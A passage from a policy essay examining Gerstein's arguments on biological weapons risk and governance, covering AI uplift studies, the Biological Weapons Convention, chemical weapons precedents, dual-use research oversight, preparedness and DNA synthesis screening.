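Gerstein has written little about AI and biology; his RAND work on AI deals with critical infrastructure. He sits on the board of the Federation of American Scientists, which held an expert roundtable in June 2025 on how the two fields define and assess the risk, and published the results as *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The main evidence on whether AI strengthens his argument comes from other people.

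General-purpose language models, such as those behind chatbots, can explain a method or suggest why an experiment failed. Specialised biological models learn from genetic or protein data and propose new designs. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), covers the governance of each separately, and the two affect Gerstein's chain differently. A chatbot might give the help that an experienced lab colleague would, which would weaken the tacit-knowledge objection. A biological model mostly helps people who can already build and test the designs it proposes.

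Early results were reassuring. At the start of 2024 RAND published an exercise in which some teams planned imaginary attacks with a language model and others with only the internet. RAND found no measurable difference in how workable the plans were. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reported that experts from OpenAI, RAND and elsewhere said that August that the language models available then did not raise the risk of a biological weapon, partly because there was too little data to train them on.

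The companies stopped offering that reassurance within a year. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic technical education make such a weapon. In July OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" in biological capability. Both companies described these steps as precautions against a risk they could not rule out, and neither had shown that a beginner could succeed with its model.

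Two experiments published in February 2026 came closer to measuring how much AI helps beginners with biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with either a language model or only the internet. Those with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and the beginners with models beat the experts on three of them. The models working alone often did better than the beginners using them.

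The other experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with language models or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, they attempted five tasks that together imitate a common research procedure. About 5 per cent of those with models completed the core sequence, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences too. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the study's design.

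The experiments seem to show that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. A model made beginners much better at answering questions about biology but hardly better, if at all, at laboratory work. But the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a useful advantage, and it tested models from mid-2025, which the companies have since replaced several times. Its participants were also complete beginners, not the people Gerstein warns about.

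Later evidence points the same way, though the gap may be narrowing. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found models getting better at biology questions but still struggling to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used to carry genes) from start to finish. On 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat.

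Specialised models have also advanced. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, writes that scientists have shown that AI can be used to produce novel viruses, but that there is still time to build defences. A RAND study's lead author similarly told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI was advancing very fast in biology, "but luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, add that safeguards are hard to set up without knowing how some of the systems will behave.

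In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked worrying uses of Claude. The users were scientists whose research could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Working scientists already have the hands-on skill that the beginners in Massachusetts lacked, but they may lack knowledge of a neighbouring speciality, which a language model supplies well. If so, AI helps Gerstein's rogue microbiologist more than it helps the amateur whom deskilling was supposed to empower, and experiments on beginners will not capture much of the change.

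## What Gerstein would have governments do

Gerstein wants governments to put more effort into the Biological Weapons Convention, even though they cannot properly verify compliance with it. His December 2015 commentary for RAND presents the treaty first of all as a norm, and a norm can restrain governments without inspectors. A defence minister who wants biological weapons has to hide the programme from allies, parliament and most of the country's own scientists, and can't threaten anybody with a weapon the government denies having.

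In 2019 Gerstein called the biological and chemical weapons treaties "important forums for dialogue", and he valued the BWC's requirement that states pass national laws, because those laws apply to private individuals. He also thought the ban suited the United States. In an April 2015 commentary for RAND, he wrote that Nixon gave up American biological weapons largely to discourage the spread of cheap weapons that might rival nuclear ones. A country with a large nuclear arsenal loses little by giving up such weapons and gains a good deal if poorer rivals give them up too.

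### The argument that the norms are eroding

By 2019 Gerstein thought the norms against biological and chemical weapons had eroded. His indicators were lower thresholds for developing biological weapons and using chemical ones, weak international support for the two treaties that ban them, and poor readiness for mass casualties.

His first indicator combines two different claims, that deskilling has reduced the training and money needed to make a biological weapon, and that governments and terrorists have become more willing to use chemical weapons they could already make. For the second claim, he cites the use of chemicals by the Syrian government and the Islamic State in the Syrian war, the killing of Kim Jong Un's half-brother with the nerve agent VX at a Malaysian airport, and the attempt to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet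 Union. He cites no comparable biological case.

Gerstein's casualty totals do not support his argument. He writes that chemical weapons killed over two million people before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and about 5,000 after 2002. The only source he cites for this history is a private online archive. The first total is hard to reach without counting the people murdered in Nazi gas chambers, since historians usually put deaths from gas in the First World War at around 90,000. If both totals were right, far fewer people would have died under the treaty than before it. His point about timing is stronger. By his account, nobody reported a chemical incident in the treaty's first five years, and then the attacks resumed.

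As evidence of weak support, Gerstein cites the disappointing review conferences of both treaties. The chemical weapons conference, in November 2018, ended without an agreed document, and Britain's representative blamed "a very small minority" that had used chemical weapons or defended those who did. As evidence of poor readiness, he cites Ebola in Africa and African swine fever, a pig disease then spreading through Asia and Europe. Poor readiness is a serious problem, but it is odd evidence of an eroding norm, because a country can be badly prepared for an attack that every government would condemn.

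### The comparison with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has much of what the BWC lacks, including declarations, inspectors and a permanent organisation in The Hague, the OPCW. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* adds that the chemical treaty has a scientific advisory board and that the BWC has no effective counterpart. Yet the chemical treaty has not worked much better, which suggests that the lack of verification is not the BWC's main problem.

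Gerstein's cases test this unevenly. North Korea, the main suspect in the airport murder, never joined the chemical treaty, and the Islamic State could not join. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of the stocks it declared. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after that. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks under inspection in September 2017. Less than six months later, Skripal was poisoned with Novichok, which was not among the stocks Russia had declared and inspectors had checked.

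But the OPCW did help to establish what had happened. Its laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison used on Skripal. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia opposed this but had no veto. Under the BWC, Russia could have blocked both a similar decision in Geneva and any Security Council investigation.

The BWC may need a standing body to investigate suspected attacks more than it needs routine inspections. An attack leaves patients and samples, which are easier to interpret than the fermenters in a vaccine plant. Gerstein does not draw this conclusion, though he complains about the consensus rule. Even a good investigation helps only if governments act on it, and he wrote that they had answered the chemical attacks with "little more than symbolic actions".

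Meier, in *Governance or Arms Control?*, points out that nobody has used biological weapons in a conflict since the Second World War, while there were repeated chemical attacks in Syria's war. By that measure, the BWC has done better without inspectors than the Chemical Weapons Convention has with them. But the weapons also differ. Chlorine works within minutes and stays roughly where soldiers release it, while an infection takes days to develop and might spread to the attacker's own troops. A country can also have weapons without using them, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme while it was a BWC member. The comparison is good evidence that inspections don't guarantee restraint, but it cannot show whether they would have exposed the Soviet programme.

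The use of nerve agents in Syria is therefore far removed from germ warfare. Assassinations are closer to it, because a killer needs very little material and both treaties cover toxins. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning in 2020 and died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. According to *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, independent laboratories analysed samples smuggled out of Russia, and findings in September 2025 confirmed a second poisoning. The Atlantic Council's *Promote the Antidote* (2026) identifies the poison as epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, and blames Russia, which denies killing him.

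James Giordano, who directs a centre on disruptive technology at the US National Defense University, notes in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (2026) that governments have treated the case as a breach of the chemical treaty. But the poisoning could also be a breach of the BWC. If the findings are right, this is the best support for Gerstein's warning since he made it, though one man's murder is weak evidence of how likely an attack on a city is.

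### American leadership and national laws

In December 2015 Gerstein asked what the United States wanted from the next Review Conference and what success would look like. He urged the government to set clear goals and build coalitions to help meet them, but did not propose the goals himself. To follow his advice, American diplomats would need to draw up a short list of proposals and win over other governments months in advance, so that anyone who objected in Geneva would be isolated.

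Isolation may embarrass a government, but that government can still block a decision. Gerstein's example is also discouraging, since the Obama administration published its goals well before the 2011 conference and still achieved little. The United States was also an awkward leader because it opposed the verification that many members wanted. It has yet to back President Trump's 2025 promise of an AI verification system with a plan that others could join.

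National laws depend less on talks in Geneva, because a government can pass one whenever it likes. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has also required all states to keep biological weapons from non-state actors. Giordano (2025) writes in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* that compliance is uneven. He proposes specific benchmarks for licensing laboratories, overseeing the most dangerous ones and enforcing the rules, along with help for countries that cannot afford these measures. Benchmarks would be more useful than Gerstein's count of national laws, which does not show whether governments enforce them.

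*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that countries usually carry out their BWC duties through export controls and laws on selected dangerous agents. These laws rely on lists that someone has to keep up to date, whereas the treaty's general purpose criterion needs no updating. The paper argues that governments should extend the laws to synthetic agents.

### Oversight of dual-use research

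Gerstein described one system of oversight in detail when he testified to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 26 April 2012 (official record: *Biological Security*, 2012). Two laboratories had recently altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and scientists were arguing about whether journals should publish the methods.

According to the transcript in FedScoop, a manager proposing a project at the Department of Homeland Security began with a checklist. A compliance office then sorted projects into three tiers. It asked whether the work used listed agents, might reveal how to produce or spread them, or included any of seven "experiments of concern" defined by a federal advisory board. It also asked whether others might see the project as a treaty violation. The projects it flagged went to a group chaired by the department's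 deputy secretary. Scientists needed approval from the department's leaders to start an experiment of concern, and new approval to change a project's scope.

The department had this power because it funded the research. Its research contracts typically let it object to publication. It had less control over grants, so it generally kept sensitive information out of grant-funded work and required researchers to report immediately if they produced any.

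The department was sensible to ask how a project would look to outsiders, given the earlier trouble over Clear Vision. But the people making the decisions all worked for the department, and foreign governments could not observe the process. Withholding a dangerous result keeps it from terrorists but also gives other countries more reason to wonder what the laboratory is doing. The department tried to reduce such suspicion by inviting foreign visitors and by briefing delegates at the 2011 Review Conference.

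Gerstein acknowledged that private companies and foreign governments fund much of the research that worried him, and that the United States does not directly control that work. He called for national laws and laboratory standards, and asked scientists to "internalize these concerns". He offered his department's procedures as one set of best practices that might not suit everyone.

The US government had already adopted part of what Gerstein proposed in a policy of 29 March 2012, which required agencies to consider the dual-use implications of research before funding it. In May 2025 President Trump went further and paused federal funding for some of the riskiest experiments on pathogens until officials had written stricter rules.

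### Preparing for an attack

The 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa convinced Gerstein that the United States was unprepared for a major biological attack. In his April 2015 commentary, he listed weak disease surveillance, a lack of reliable bedside tests, poor infection control and too few spare hospital beds. These failures make one another worse. If surveillance misses the first cluster of patients and doctors have no quick test, they may give the wrong treatment or put infectious people in an ordinary ward.

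He also criticised the "one bug, one drug" approach, in which companies develop a separate treatment for each disease. Because an attacker can choose the germ, a government that prepares this way has to guess years ahead which one it will be. The alternative is a method that manufacturers can quickly adapt to a new germ. In 2019 Gerstein complained that treatments still took over a decade to license, and that ZMapp, an antibody treatment for Ebola, was still in testing. By the end of 2020, American regulators had approved two other antibody treatments for Ebola and authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines, less than a year after scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence. That was a great improvement, but even a vaccine developed in a year would come too late for the victims of an anthrax release.

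Gerstein complained that official attention had drifted towards natural disease. As evidence, he compared a 2004 presidential directive on biological warfare and attacks with a 2015 report, from a panel led by Joe Lieberman and Tom Ridge, that covered both deliberate attacks and natural outbreaks. Trevor Smith, a Canadian official, gives the usual reply in *Make science evolve into a One Health approach to improve health*. He argues that cooperation between health and security agencies helps against every biological threat, "whether natural, accidental or deliberate in origin".

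Gerstein partly agrees, since he drew his own list of gaps from a natural outbreak. A hospital that can isolate Ebola patients can also isolate the victims of a biological attack. His complaint is more convincing about work that health agencies don't do, such as gathering intelligence, tracing an attacker and negotiating in Geneva. A health ministry that spends its money where it expects the most deaths will reasonably choose influenza, so somebody else has to pay for that work.

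By late 2026 the US Army, at least, was planning for deliberate attacks as well as natural disease. Defense One's *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (2026) describes a new strategy to prepare troops to fight in a "bio-contested environment" by 2035. The plan has nine years to run, and Gerstein complained in 2015 that two administrations had only partly carried out their directives on biodefence. Surveillance also remains weak, and the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* finds that health systems often identify a threat after it has begun to spread. It recommends more testing of wastewater and air.

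### Revising the treaty

In 2017 Gerstein and Giordano published a four-page article in the journal *Health Security*, "Rethinking the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention?" DiEuliis and Giordano (2017), in *Gene editing using CRISPR/Cas9*, cite it for the idea of widening the international discussion so that experts assess every new biological tool's potential as a weapon. DeFranco, DiEuliis and Giordano (2020), in *Redefining Neuroweapons*, cite it when they suggest that treaties may have to change how they categorise and identify dangerous agents. They worry that people could modify microbes to "side-step" the BWC.

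A wider discussion would help, because diplomats need to know about a technique before they can regulate it. The case for new categories is weaker, since the ban already covers modified microbes and export lists need changing more than the treaty does. NTI's INTENT framework likewise keeps the existing definition and is meant to give governments a consistent way to apply it.

Giordano now asks for more. In December 2025 he proposed an annex to the BWC that members would update regularly, with shared terms for new techniques and agreed signs of suspicious activity. He also proposed voluntary visits by experts from other countries and a forum for companies and universities. At the time, he wrote that new technology did not make existing treaties obsolete. In April 2026 he called for a "revised, robust, and operationally relevant" BWC that explicitly addresses the new risks. *Breaking (Bad)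 Biotech* (Giordano 2026) describes the present treaty in its abstract as "not well suited" to them.

One of Gerstein's two examples in April is the discovery of thousands of vials, some labelled as pathogens, in Reedley, California. He thinks it illustrates progress in molecular design. Labelled vials and refrigerators are better evidence of a lack of inspections than of such progress, a problem California could fix without changing the treaty.

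An annex might help inspectors and licensing officials, but a state could argue that anything missing from it was allowed. Members would have to insist that the general purpose criterion still came first, and they might not manage to. In 2023 the biosecurity expert Gregory Koblentz, whom the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes, found it "worrisome" that members could not agree on wording to ensure that Article I covers genome-edited agents. A formal amendment binds only the members that accept it, so the governments that cause the most concern could keep the old text.

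### Smaller groups and DNA orders

Koblentz would rather work around the deadlock. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *A Plan B to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2022) introduces an article he co-wrote, which finds the treaty's scope broad enough but the means of updating it "no longer fit for purpose". The article recommends "minilateral" strategies, in which a smaller group of willing countries agrees on rules and applies them. Gerstein also wanted coalitions, but as a way to make a Review Conference succeed.

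The Australia Group already works this way. Its members agree on which pathogens and equipment need an export licence, and each enforces the list through its own laws. Cross (2021) describes the BWC as the foundation for the group, so even this alternative to negotiating in Geneva relies on the norm that the treaty established. Countries outside the group often see it as a club of rich exporters that denies them technology. Giordano notes that the group cannot replace obligations that bind everyone.

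Gene synthesis is a good candidate for the same treatment. Laboratories order DNA from companies that build it from a digital sequence. A company can screen an order by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Gerstein did not mention screening in his 2012 testimony or his 2015 and 2019 articles, but it would give governments a practical way, through national laws, to stop the rogue microbiologist he describes before the laboratory work begins.

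Governments have only partly adopted it. The Belfer Center finds that American rules have improved screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. It recommends requiring screening for all orders longer than 50 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, and requiring companies to report customers who fail the checks. It also recommends a central system to detect people who split an order among several suppliers, since each company sees only its own part.

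*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) recommends that BWC members explicitly recognise the screening of DNA orders as consistent with the treaty. This would help to answer importing countries that regard such checks as a breach of their right to peaceful trade in biology. The chapter also calls for shared best practices and for governments to align their domestic and international controls. A few countries with large DNA suppliers could start without waiting for the rest, but a customer could evade their checks by finding one careless company elsewhere.
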